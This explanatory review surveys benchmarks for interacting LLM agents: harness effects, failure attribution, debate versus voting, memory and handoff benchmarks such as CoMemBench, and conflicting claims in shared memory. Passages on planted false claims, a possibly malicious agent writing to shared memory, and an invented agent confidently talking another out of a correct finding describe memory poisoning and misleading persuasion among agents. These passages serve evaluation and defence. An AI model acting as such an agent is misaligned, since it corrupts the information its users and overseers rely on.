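# Benchmarks for memory limits, disagreement and persuasion among interacting LLM agents

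## What is being tested when language-model agents interact

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that read one another's output while they work on a task. Each agent runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Developers build these systems to write software, search the web and analyse financial filings, often by giving each agent one part of the job. A benchmark for them is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Many benchmarks record only whether the group completed the task. Others also try to measure whether a fact reaches the agent that needs it, what agents do when their answers differ, how one agent changes another's answer, and whether the group can do more than its members can alone.

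Much of this work goes back to 2023, when Yilun Du and colleagues tested a procedure they called multiagent debate, in which several copies of a model answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The same year, Jintian Zhang and colleagues used ideas from social psychology to study collaborating agents. Psychologists had studied how human teams share information and reach decisions long before language models existed. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues published evidence that human groups, like individuals, differ in a general ability to perform well across tasks.

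### Agents, memory and the software around the model

An agent is an LLM that runs in a loop. Software passes messages to the model, the model produces a reply or a call to a tool such as a search engine, and the software carries out the call and returns the result. An LLM on its own keeps nothing between calls. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a memory to the loop. The agent retrieves relevant material from this memory before it acts, and later adds a record of what happened. Unlike a chatbot, which responds to a user, an agent may take instructions from other agents, as *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

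The context window is the text a model can take into account when it produces its next output. Its maximum length is measured in tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formally describes an agent whose history grows with every action and its result, and the software cuts the history when it exceeds the limit. An external memory store is a file or database outside the model. It can hold far more than the window, but its contents affect the next output only after the software copies them into the window. A fact can therefore be in the store without affecting the agent's work, for instance because the search that fills the window used the wrong keyword.

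In each round, every agent takes a turn reading the messages available to it and writing its own. The topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom, or which task depends on which. Kim and colleagues compare four topologies. In an independent group, the agents work alone and one component collects their outputs. In a centralised group, everything goes through an orchestrator, a lead agent that hands out work and checks it. In a decentralised group, all the agents write to each other. A hybrid group has an orchestrator plus some direct messages between the other agents.

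The harness is everything around the model in a test: prompts, tools, message rules and software. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the agent harness, which turns a model into an agent, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tasks and grades them. A score therefore measures the model and the agent harness together. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites results from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, on which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under one harness and 55.4% under another. That 9.5-point gap is larger than the spread among six leading models under the first harness, which scored within 4.9 points of one another. The harness's effect on model rankings varies by benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) puts the consistency of rankings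 across harnesses at 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 on OnlineMind2Web, though the latter figure has a wide margin of error.

When several agents interact, the harness also determines the number of rounds, which messages each agent sees, what gets cut when the context window is full, and when discussion stops. Whether the agents agree depends partly on those rules.

### One wrong report, four causes

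In an invented example, a company wants to know whether it can leave a supply contract during the first year. Three agents each read part of the contract, and a lead agent writes the conclusion. Agent A reads the main text, where clause 9 lets either party terminate on 30 days' notice. Agent B reads the schedules, where Schedule 2 commits the company to monthly purchases for 24 months. Agent C reads the general terms, where clause 27 says that a schedule prevails over the main text if the two conflict. The company must therefore stay for two years, but the lead agent writes that it can leave on 30 days' notice.

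A memory failure could produce that sentence. All three agents report their clauses in the first round, then spend two rounds on liability and data protection. By the time the lead agent writes, the transcript no longer fits in its context window, so the harness has dropped the oldest messages. The lead agent can still see clause 9, because Agent A happened to repeat it later, but not Schedule 2 or clause 27.

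In another run, the lead agent has all three findings in view, but Agents A and B still hold opposite conclusions when the rounds run out. The lead agent has to settle the disagreement and does so badly, preferring the main text because termination clauses usually appear there.

Persuasion acts earlier, before findings reach the lead agent. Suppose Agent A, which hasn't seen Schedule 2, confidently writes that the schedule only forecasts volumes. Agent B, which had read it correctly, then withdraws its finding, and the lead agent receives what looks like a consensus.

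Finally, the group can fail even when no message is lost and no agent changes its answer. Agent B treats Schedule 2 as a matter of pricing and leaves it out of its report on termination. Agent C treats clause 27 as boilerplate. Each choice is defensible given what the agent has read. Together the agents hold every fact they need, but none of them combines the facts. Psychologists call a task with this structure a hidden profile.

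A grader comparing the report with the correct answer would give all four runs a zero, even though the failures need different fixes. A longer context window would fix the run with the dropped messages but not the other three. Requiring agents to defend their findings against objections might preserve Agent B's reading, but it wouldn't help where Agent B never reported it. A correct report would also be weak evidence that the agents had avoided these failures, because the lead agent might lose clause 27 and still guess that the longer commitment applies.

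Even with the full transcript of messages and tool calls, LLM-based methods often fail to identify the step that caused a failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and tested whether such methods could name the responsible component and the decisive step. With complete records, the paper's main method found the right component 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs each agent had received and the description of the system, step accuracy fell to 17%. Newer models do somewhat better on a different collection. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They identified the failing step in 43 to 52% of short runs (nine steps on average)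 and 25 to 39% of long runs (29 steps on average). There are so few long runs that a single transcript can change a score by about 3.6 points.

Failures are hard to attribute partly because a run can have more than one cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a step decisive if correcting it would have rescued the run, and several steps can meet that condition. The persuasion run would have succeeded if Agent A had sent a sounder message, if Agent B had been firmer, or if the lead agent had opened Schedule 2 itself. When a later agent had the job of catching the mistake, Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to that agent. This is a sensible convention for engineers who want to know what to fix, but it does not establish a single cause. Even with this convention, agreement among their expert annotators before discussion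 was 0.72 on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### What MultiAgentBench adds to a pass rate

Some benchmarks therefore score the process while it runs. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025), an early and broad example, has six scenarios. In four, the agents work together to draft a research proposal, build structures in the video game Minecraft, diagnose a faulty database or write software. In the other two, they compete in a bargaining exercise and in Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves try to eliminate the villagers.

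Each task has a list of milestones. During the run a separate LLM checks which milestones the group has reached and which agents contributed. If agent j contributed to nⱼ of the M milestones, its individual score is nⱼ/M, and the group's score is the average over all N agents:

KPI = (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / (N × M)

KPI stands for key performance indicator. In the contract review, the milestones might be to report clause 9, report Schedule 2, report clause 27 and reconcile them, which gives M = 4 with N = 4 agents. The runs with the memory failure, the unsettled disagreement and the persuasion each reach three milestones, with one agent contributing to each milestone, and score 3/16. The run in which the agents never pool their facts reaches only the first milestone and scores 1/16. The measure therefore distinguishes the failure to pool facts from the other three failures, but gives those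 three the same score.

The formula also gives larger groups lower scores when only one agent contributes to each milestone. A group of four that reaches every milestone this way scores 1/4, while a single agent that reaches them all scores 1. Zhu and colleagues found that the KPI fell as they increased the number of agents from one to seven in the research scenario, and attributed this to the growing complexity of collaboration. Some of the fall could come from dividing by the number of agents.

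Besides tracking milestones, the benchmark gives a task score for the final product and a coordination score, for which an LLM rates the agents' communication and planning on a five-point scale. Agents can do well on one score and badly on the other. In Minecraft, Llama 3.1 70B scored 75 out of 100 for coordination but only 0.21 for the task, because good discussion did not make up for an inability to build. GPT-4o-mini scored lower for coordination, at 61.5, but 33.6 for the task. The coordination ratings have had only a limited check against human judgment, in which six annotators rated 60 tasks, all from Werewolf. The largest gap between the human and LLM averages was 0.61 points, for GPT-4o-mini's communication.

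MultiAgentBench also varies the topology, or the pattern in which agents pass messages. In a star, one planner directs all the other agents, and a tree adds planners between the top and the bottom. In a chain, each agent passes work to the next, and in a graph-mesh the agents talk directly to each other. On the research tasks, the graph-mesh did best, while the tree did worst and used many tokens. This ranking covers only one scenario, and the five models in the main experiment, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.3 70B, are far behind those of late 2026. The design is of more lasting use than the ranking because it keeps the tasks and the model the same and changes only the message pattern, so any difference in results beyond chance variation between runs must come from the pattern. A pass rate for a single setup can't show that effect. The milestones also record how far the group got and which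 agents contributed.

### What to compare a group with

MultiAgentBench's main results compare models with one another. Whether using a group of agents was worthwhile is a separate question, and testing it properly requires three comparisons.

One comparison is with a single agent that has all the information. In the contract review, this agent would read the whole document. If it also gets the answer wrong, the model probably cannot do the legal reasoning, and better messages would not have helped. If it succeeds, the division of labour probably caused the failure. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect the single agent to do well. Messages between agents derive from the material the agents have read, so they cannot contain more information about the right answer than that material does, a principle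 known as the data processing inequality. This favours the single agent only to the extent that it makes good use of everything in its context window.

Tran and Kiela tested the point on questions that require several linked facts, using models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 families. Every design could use the same number of tokens for reasoning. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% correct, compared with 38.8% for debate and 37.9% for a chain of agents. With 10,000 tokens, debate averaged 42.0% and the single agent 42.6%. The order reversed at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. It also reversed when the experimenters replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, where the chain of agents did better than the single agent.

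Interacting agents can also be compared with independent agents who vote. Several copies of the model answer without seeing each other's work, and the most common answer wins. This comparison is needed because repeated attempts raise accuracy even without interaction. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reanalyzed the results of a 2025 study of debate by Choi and colleagues, which covered 14 pairings of model and benchmark. Accuracy averaged 67.0% for a single attempt, 71.5% for debate among five agents, and 74.7% for a vote among those agents' first answers, before any discussion. Debate's gain over a single attempt therefore doesn't show that discussion helped. A vote doesn't control for the extra turns in which debaters can reconsider, so the reflection control gives agents those turns without the other agents' messages.

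The remaining comparison holds computing effort equal. Debate is expensive because agents read each other's messages as well as writing their own. For K agents and T rounds, with each agent reading only the previous round, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that one debate uses as many tokens as

k = KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

independent answers, where r is the share of an answer's tokens that the model generates, as opposed to the prompt. Five agents debating for three rounds with r at one half use as much as 35 independent answers. A vote among five is therefore a cheap opponent. If debate loses to it, the case is closed, because debate had more to spend. If debate wins, the extra spending may be the reason, and a claim of benefit needs a vote that costs at least as much.

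Many published gains have not met this standard. In nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in which a group beat a single attempt and the same study also reported a vote or similar pooling of independent attempts. In 53 of them, the group did no better than the pooled attempts. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical audits, so the proportion can't be generalised to the whole literature, and most of the 53 gains were already within the range of chance when compared with a single attempt.

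However, groups sometimes outperform single agents when effort is equal. Kim and colleagues gave groups and single agents the same total number of reasoning-and-action steps, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a financial analysis benchmark, where agents can look into different sources in parallel, centralised groups averaged 63.1% and single agents 34.9%. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, where each step depends on the one before, single agents averaged 56.8% and independent groups 17.0%. Token use and cost can differ even when the number of steps is the same, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large swing between tasks.

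## Remembering information and passing it to the right agent

Whether a group does better than a single agent depends partly on what its agents do with a fact after reading it. Researchers call this memory, but the word covers at least five abilities, and an agent can have one without another.

### Five meanings of memory

Capacity is the amount of text an agent can hold, in its context window or in an external store. Recall is the ability to find a particular fact in that text. Revision is the ability to replace a fact when a later one supersedes it. When several agents work together, two other abilities matter: sharing, which is getting a fact to the agent that needs it, and isolation, which is keeping stale, unverified or irrelevant information from changing an agent's work.

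Suppose the parties to the supply contract sign an amendment that cuts the purchase commitment from 24 months to 12. An agent has enough capacity if it can hold both documents, and it also has recall if it can quote Schedule 2 and the amendment on request. If it then tells the company it must stay for 24 months, it lacks revision.

Now suppose Agent B sends the lead agent the signed amendment and an earlier, unsigned draft. The group has shared the right fact, but if the lead agent relies on the draft, isolation has failed. An agent that receives no messages has perfect isolation but no sharing.

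In the coordination games in the next section, experimenters change capacity directly by limiting how many past interactions each agent sees. The benchmarks below mostly test the other four abilities.

### A single agent with a long history

*Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which has 2,071 questions about texts of roughly 100,000 to 1.4 million tokens. The agent receives each text in pieces, with an instruction to memorise every piece, and answers questions only at the end, so it has to decide what to keep before it receives the questions.

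The benchmark tests four competencies. Accurate retrieval means finding the right passage in documents, chat histories or novels. Test-time learning means learning a new task from examples in the conversation, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories. Long-range understanding means drawing on a whole text, for instance to summarise a novel or solve the mystery in a detective story. Selective forgetting means answering from the current version of a fact when an earlier version contradicts it, though the agent doesn't have to delete the earlier version. Accurate retrieval tests recall and selective forgetting tests revision, while the other two combine memory with learning and reasoning.

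Hu and colleagues built the FactConsolidation dataset to test selective forgetting. It uses pairs of statements, one true and one rewritten to contradict it. The rewritten statement always comes later and has a higher serial number, and the agent's prompt includes a rule that the newest statement is correct. Single-hop questions are about one fact, such as the country where someone created a tool. Multi-hop questions require the agent to combine several facts, for example to find where a person's spouse died.

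GPT-4.1-mini was better at recalling facts than at keeping track of updates to them. It correctly answered 83% of the questions that depended on a single passage but only 36% of those about a single updated fact, even though its window of a million tokens could hold the whole text in both tests. GPT-4o correctly answered 60% of the questions about a single updated fact, although its window of 128,000 tokens could hold only about half the text. Losing the oldest text may even have helped GPT-4o by removing some of the outdated facts.

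GPT-5-mini scored highest of all the agents on multi-hop questions about updated facts, at 28%, and most of the others scored 5% or less. These questions are answerable when the text is short. The reasoning model o4-mini got 80% right with 6,000 tokens of text, but only 14% with 32,000. GPT-4o fell from 28% to 10% over the same range. Both lengths fit easily in its context window, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the drop.

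External memory didn't reliably help with recall either. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software picks the passages in an external store that best match the question. Hu and colleagues tested twelve RAG systems on accurate retrieval, and only five scored higher than the underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, although the paper concludes that most did. GPT-4o-mini averaged 49.2% with the most recent text in its window. This is a weak result for RAG, because the texts were longer than the window and the model had to answer without the oldest parts. RAG systems also did worse at long-range understanding, which requires more than a few retrieved passages. The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

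### Recalling a fact and acting on it

Several developers of memory systems compete on LoCoMo, a recall test that Adyasha Maharana and colleagues published in 2024. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) describes how Maharana's team built it. Two agents with assigned personalities converse over as many as 32 sessions, following a timeline of events in their lives, and human annotators check the conversations for consistency. The questions fall into five groups: single facts, combinations of facts, dates, general knowledge and adversarial questions.

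*Beyond Recall* (2026) lists the original scores as 32.1% for GPT-4-turbo, 41.4% for the best retrieval set-up and 87.9% for humans. By 2026 the developers of Mem0, a commercial memory system, put its score at 91.6%. Another system, Eywa, answered 1,389 of 1,540 questions correctly (90.2%) when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to *Eywa* (2026). These scores don't establish that the systems remember better than people, because the usual set of 1,540 questions leaves out the adversarial ones and another LLM grades the answers.

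LoCoMo is also a weak test of memory capacity. *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It* (Khan, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) notes that the longest conversation in the ten-conversation version has 23,864 tokens, which a current model can read all at once.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks*, call performance on LoCoMo "near-saturated" and ask whether it carries over to tasks in which an agent must act on what it remembers. Their benchmark, MemoryArena, has 701 tasks, each a series of subtasks in separate sessions. An agent might buy a television in one session and, in a later one, have to choose a stand that fits it. In the travel tasks, people join a group trip one at a time, and a newcomer may ask for a hotel rated at least two levels above another traveller's. The remaining tasks cover web searches in which conditions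 accumulate, and proofs in mathematics and physics that build on earlier results.

In the main results of the MemoryArena paper, the 13 agent set-ups solved between 9 and 20% of tasks, averaged over the five sets of tasks. None of them solved any group travel tasks, and success reached 60% only in physics, which has just 20 tasks. These results don't support two statements in a survey of agent memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) says that agents with near-perfect LoCoMo scores fall to between 40 and 60% in MemoryArena, and that replacing an active memory agent with one that relies on a long context cut task completion from over 80% to about 45%.

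Many of the paper's figures between 40 and 60% are progress scores, which measure the share of subtasks an agent completes. On the shopping tasks, the progress score averaged 52%, while full success averaged 2%. For example, an agent that picks four of six compatible products has made progress but hasn't solved the task.

Active memory wasn't clearly better than a long context. GPT-5-mini solved 16% of tasks on average with its whole history in the context window, 12 to 14% with five dedicated memory systems, and 17 to 20% with four retrieval methods. Retrieval helped most in web searches, where the record of one subtask can exceed 120,000 tokens.

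The gap between the two benchmarks is therefore larger than the survey states, but poor memory accounts for only part of it. Unlike LoCoMo, MemoryArena also requires mathematics, planning and shopping under constraints. He et al. found that some agents failed to remember the information they needed, while others had it but failed to use it.

The underlying model also matters a great deal. On the travel tasks, where the full success rate was zero, He and colleagues gave partial credit for each constraint a plan satisfied, and Gemini 3 Flash earned 62%. In *Harness the Memory* (2026), agents running on the much smaller Qwen3-8B earned 2.6 to 4.0% on the same measure, whichever memory method they used. We can't tell whether a memory method helps on a task that the model can barely begin.

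### Conversations with several people

Memory systems for personal assistants usually assume one user, so when that user states a new preference, the system can overwrite the old one. In a group, two people may hold different preferences at the same time, and the right answer to "what did I ask for?" depends on who is asking. The same word can also mean different things to different speakers. For example, "token" means a unit of text to someone working on language models and a credential to someone designing a login system.

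In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) generated workplace conversations with these features in technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance. They first built a graph of projects, topics, phases of work and people, and gave each person a role and a writing style. Software followed a path through the graph to choose each message's author and place in the discussion, and GPT-5 wrote the text. About 60% of messages reply within a thread, 20% open a new thread and 20% link two projects. The software also introduced factual slips, disagreements and occasional reversals of earlier decisions.

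Each question has a named asker and belongs to one of six types, which require an agent to connect scattered messages, report the latest decision, interpret a term as the asker uses it, resolve words such as "my", work out dates, or recognise that the conversation doesn't contain the answer. An LLM drafted the questions, and an agent with a search tool tried to answer them. If the agent succeeded, the LLM made the question harder, and only questions the agent failed to answer entered the benchmark. Low scores therefore partly reflect how Yang and colleagues selected the questions, so comparisons between systems are more informative than the scores themselves.

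The best memory system, Hindsight, averaged 46.0%. BM25, a keyword search method that long predates language models, averaged 43.2%. It ranks messages by the words they share with the question, giving more weight to rare words. BM25 beat the other four memory systems, which scored between 25.7% (Mem0) and 39.7% (HippoRAG), even though the selection process had removed questions that a search-based agent could answer.

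Yang and colleagues trace the result to ingestion, the stage at which a memory system converts messages into its own records. Many systems extract short facts and can lose who spoke, which message the speaker was answering and the exact words. BM25 keeps the original messages. Depending on the system, 41 to 79% of questions failed because the system didn't retrieve the message containing the answer, and 7 to 24% failed even though it did. Mem0 correctly answered only 4.7% of the questions about changed decisions, because it stored new statements beside the old ones without determining which speaker's statement now applied.

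Keyword search does poorly when the asker and the original speaker use different words. On ambiguous terms, BM25 scored 14.2%, against 37.7% for Hindsight. The comparison as a whole may be unfair to the memory systems, because they used GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, to extract facts, while GPT-5 answered the questions. The systems often discarded useful information with GPT-4o-mini, but a stronger model might preserve more.

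### How CoMemBench measures sharing and isolation

GroupMemBench has many speakers but only one agent that remembers. *COMEMBENCH* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines how information passes between agents that each do part of a job. It defines a collaborative memory boundary as the line between what an agent should and should not use at a given step. The same result can fall on either side of this line, because one agent may need it while another working on a separate branch may not, and a later correction may make it wrong for both.

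CoMemBench has 800 workflows, 200 in each of four domains: operating office and business software, repairing code, answering questions from a fixed set of documents, and proving theorems. An average workflow has about ten steps and 18 required handoffs. Automatic checks decide whether each step succeeded, so the step scores don't depend on an LLM's opinion. These checks include software tests, inspection of the application's state and a compiler for formal proofs.

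The workflows combine five dependency patterns:

- In a chain, one step's result goes to the next step.
- In a split-join, separate branches work independently until a later step combines their results.
- In reuse, several later steps need the same result.
- In overlap, steps share some of their inputs but not others.
- In bounded revision, a check fails, an agent makes one repair, and the repaired result replaces the earlier one.

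Almost every workflow contains the first four patterns, and about half contain a revision, so Zhao and colleagues cannot sort whole workflows into five groups. They compare the patterns by looking at individual steps instead.

Each workflow has a clean version and a polluted version, which are identical except that the polluted one adds one plausible but inapplicable item to the inputs of one step. The item may come from the wrong branch, have the wrong kind of content, be unverified, describe a finished action as still to do, concern the wrong object, or be out of date. The agents receive no warning about it.

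#### Verified Handoff Success

This measure concerns sharing. It takes the steps that depend on earlier work and keeps those whose required predecessors have all passed their checks. A step then counts as a success if the necessary results reach it in their current version, the agent uses them, and the step passes its own check:

Verified Handoff Success = successful eligible steps / all eligible steps

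In a workflow for repairing a billing program, one agent reproduces the bug, a second locates the faulty file, a third writes the repair, a fourth writes a test, and a fifth runs the test on the repaired program. If the first three agents succeed but the fourth fails, the fifth has no working test to run. The handoff score counts only steps that have a predecessor and whose inputs all succeeded, so it excludes the first and fifth steps. Two of the remaining three steps succeeded, which gives a handoff score of 2/3, or 67%. The completion rate is 3/5, or 60%, because it covers the whole workflow and counts the fifth step as a failure even though that agent never received a working test.

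#### Isolation Challenge Success

This measure compares the two versions of a workflow. It includes a pair only if the step under test succeeds in the clean run, and then asks whether it still succeeds in the polluted run:

Isolation Challenge Success = steps that succeed in both runs / steps that succeed in the clean run

In the polluted version of the billing workflow, the agent writing the repair might also receive an old report that names the wrong file. Isolation holds if the agent ignores the report and its repair passes, and fails if it edits the wrong file. Suppose the clean step succeeds in eight of ten such pairs, and the polluted step succeeds in six of those eight. The score is 6/8, or 75%, because it excludes the two pairs whose clean step failed.

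Leaving them out avoids attributing a failure to pollution when the agent could not do the step anyway. But weak agents then have few eligible pairs, so one or two cases can change their scores a lot. Agents also vary from run to run. A step that succeeded once might fail the next time without any pollution, and the formula would count this as an isolation failure. A second clean run would show how often that happens.

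#### Results by memory method

Zhao and colleagues compared memory methods using the same workers, tools, required handoffs and model (Qwen3.8-27B), varying only what else the agents could see. Each pair of figures in the table gives Verified Handoff Success, then Isolation Challenge Success, in per cent.

| Memory method | Additional information available | Software tools | Code | Document questions | Code workflows completed |
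|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | None | 84.0 / 97.1 | 89.5 / 89.4 | 83.9 / 60.9 | 0.0 |
| Full context | All earlier results | 86.7 / 72.4 | 89.1 / 71.9 | 88.6 / 80.6 | 16.0 |
| Shared retrieval | The four most similar results | 86.4 / 70.6 | 90.8 / 73.9 | 88.4 / 75.0 | 18.0 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 85.5 / 86.3 | 89.6 / 89.1 | 84.7 / 73.9 | 2.0 |
| A-Mem | Linked notes | 86.6 / 87.9 | 88.4 / 63.9 | 85.6 / 71.9 | 18.4 |
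| PlugMem | Records in a graph | 85.1 / 90.0 | 88.9 / 91.3 | 83.9 / 52.9 | 0.0 |

Sharing scores differ by less than five points within each domain, partly because every method, including local only, delivers the required handoffs by design. Isolation scores differ much more. Showing agents all earlier results (full context) lowered isolation from 97.1 to 72.4% with software tools and from 89.4 to 71.9% with code. On document questions, however, full context had the best isolation score of the six methods. The trade-off that Zhao and colleagues describe, in which broader access helps agents make progress but weakens isolation, therefore depends on the task.

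The code results show that the isolation score alone is a poor basis for choosing a method. The three methods with the best isolation completed between 0 and 2% of the workflows, while the other three completed 16 to 18%. Wider access exposed agents to misleading items, but it also seems to have given them information that the required handoffs left out. In formal mathematics, no method completed a workflow. Isolation scores there ranged from 0 to 52.4%, but so few steps succeeded in the clean runs that this ranking means little.

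Zhao and colleagues also tested ten complete agent systems, which organised their own communication. With the same Qwen model, SMoA reached 72.4% for handoffs in the software-tool workflows, but only 10.1% for isolation across all domains. All ten systems handled handoffs best in chains, but there was no consistent order for isolation. EvoMAS scored 72.7% for isolation in split-joins and 14.3% in reuse. It resisted 80.0% of items from the wrong branch but only 20.7% of unverified ones. These breakdowns rest on small and unequal sets of pairs, so they are better evidence that isolation varies within a system than that any one system is best.

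### Where contradictions disappear

CoMemBench specifies which results each agent needs. In many real jobs nobody knows this in advance, and agents may leave out facts that seem unimportant on their own, as Agents B and C did in the contract review.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* with 11 due-diligence tasks, in which agents review a company's documents and report warning signs. The researchers planted 73 conflicts by changing a number in some places but not others, so two documents might give different revenues for the same year. A successful report had to point out the discrepancy and describe it accurately. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the reports.

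In the condition without delegation, one agent read the documents and wrote the report. With optional delegation, a lead agent could read documents, assign them to workers, or do both. With required delegation, each worker read its own share of the documents, and the lead agent could see only what the workers sent. GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each did every task twice in each condition, with similar spending. This gave 438 chances to detect a conflict in each condition.

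The table follows the two conflicting claims through the work. The figures are percentages of those 438 cases.

| Stage | No delegation | Optional delegation | Required delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents retrieved both claims | 50.2 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| The lead or single agent had both | 50.2 | 54.8 | 24.4 |
| The final report contained both | 18.3 | 25.8 | 15.8 |
| The report identified the conflict | 16.2 | 24.2 | 13.2 |

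Requiring delegation raised retrieval of both claims from 50.2% to 68.7%, but detection fell from 16.2% to 13.2%. The largest loss occurred when workers reported to the lead agent. Workers retrieved both claims in 301 cases but reported both in only 106 (35.2%). At least one claim was missing from their reports in 73.2% of cases where different workers had read the two claims, and in 50.5% of cases where one worker had read both. A worker could have accurately summarized its own documents and still left out the number the lead agent needed.

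Some conflicts were lost later, when the lead agent had both claims but didn't connect them. It identified 72.2% of conflicts when one worker supplied both claims, but 17.1% when the claims came from separate workers. The lead agent's reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a worker that sees both claims can notice the conflict and explain it. The lead agent then only has to copy that explanation into the report. The 17.1% figure also comes from only about 35 cases.

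Delegation worked better when the division of documents happened to give both conflicting claims to the same worker. In those cases, required delegation led to detection of 34.2% of these conflicts, compared with 22.5% for the single agent. When the claims went to different workers, the detection rate was 10.0% with required delegation and 18.9% for the single agent.

The evidence for the loss at the handoff is much stronger than the evidence for the overall fall in detection. The overall fall is 13 of 438 cases, which aren't independent because the same conflicts recur across models and runs. Detection fell by 5.5 percentage points for each GPT model but rose by 2.1 points for Haiku, which also accounted for most of the gain in retrieval. Requiring delegation also changed several things at once. It forced the lead agent to use workers, divided the documents and barred the lead agent from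 reading them.

Optional delegation had the highest detection rate for all three models, but the models used it differently. Haiku used workers in all 22 runs, while the GPT models used them in fewer than half, and their workers supplied both claims in only one of 146 cases. The GPT models' higher detection rate therefore can't have come from conflicts that workers passed on. Zhang and colleagues reasonably recommend letting agents read overlapping documents and having the lead agent check the sources.

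### Whether to choose a winner

Even when both claims reach a shared memory, the agents may not see both, because many memory systems resolve contradictions automatically, often by keeping the newest claim. FactConsolidation rewards this rule because its prompt states that the newest fact is correct. In a shared memory, however, the newest claim may come from a mistaken or malicious agent.

Khan and colleagues compared two policies for passing conflicting claims to agents in DebateGraph, a memory system for debating agents. It stores facts as links between people, things and properties, with the source and date of each. They used LoCoMo conversations and added a false claim that contradicted the right answer and was dated 30 days after the true claim. The memory passed the agents either its top-ranked claim alone or all the competing claims in ranked order, with their sources and other details.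 Three agents then debated for two rounds, and a judge gave the answer. The agents and the judge all ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025.

Showing the contradictions raised the F1 score from 0.116 to 0.456, a gain of 0.340 (95% confidence interval 0.267 to 0.414). F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The false claim succeeded on 7 of the 122 questions, down from 22. Both versions used almost the same number of tokens.

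The first run of this test produced a gain of only 0.084 because of a flaw that Khan and colleagues found in their set-up. The software considered at most 40 stored facts per question and chose them by their position in the graph and their trust scores, not by relevance, so it retrieved only 12 of the 51 planted contradictions. In the other cases, the two versions gave the agents identical text, so their results could differ only by chance. Raising the limit to 200 allowed the software to retrieve 40 of the 51. The larger effect comes from a new run with this limit and all 122 available contradictions.

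Changing a test after seeing its result can produce a more flattering number. Khan and colleagues reduced this risk by publishing both results and repeating their other comparisons with the new limit. Under that limit, two features that had seemed harmless lowered F1 by 0.075 and 0.096. One was a filter meant to keep false claims out of the memory. It gave higher trust to claims about people and things already in the store, which included every planted claim. In a separate check of the filter alone, even the best version rejected only 3 of 122 planted claims. Checking whether a new claim fits what is already in memory is therefore a poor way to keep out plausible lies.

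The size of the gain still depends on the method used for comparison. The memory ranked newer claims above older ones, and the false claim was always newer, so passing on only the top-ranked claim was especially likely to leave out the true one. A better ranking rule might narrow the gap. On a second set of questions, based on Wikipedia articles, the gain was 0.111 when a contradiction reached the agents, but over all questions it was too small to distinguish from zero. The finding also applies only to what a memory should do once it has selected facts to show. On LoCoMo, giving the agents the entire conversation was more accurate than any retrieval method, but it used about 147,000 tokens per question, compared with 11,000.

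The result supports designs such as *MELD* (2026), a protocol for combining the memories of several agents. *MELD* records a contradiction as a link between the two claims and leaves the choice between them for later. In the document reviews, though, such a record would have helped only if the workers had passed on both numbers.

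## How the length of memory changes whether a group agrees

CoMemBench and the due-diligence tests measured how agents used the memory they had. In simple coordination games, experimenters can instead vary the memory window, which is the number of past interactions an agent is shown, and observe how this affects whether the group agrees.

### The naming game

The naming game models how a group can come to share a word without anyone choosing it for them. Luc Steels published an early version in 1995, and researchers have since run it with simple programs and human volunteers. Most versions for LLM agents repeat four steps:

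1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name, often a single letter, from the same list, without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records both letters and the result. If the memory is full, the oldest entry drops out.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave 24 agents ten letters to choose from and a memory window of five. No letter was better than any other, and the agents earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed. Any agent could meet any other, and the prompt didn't mention a group. The agents still reached consensus, all using the same letter, with each of the four models tested, from Llama 2 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached consensus.

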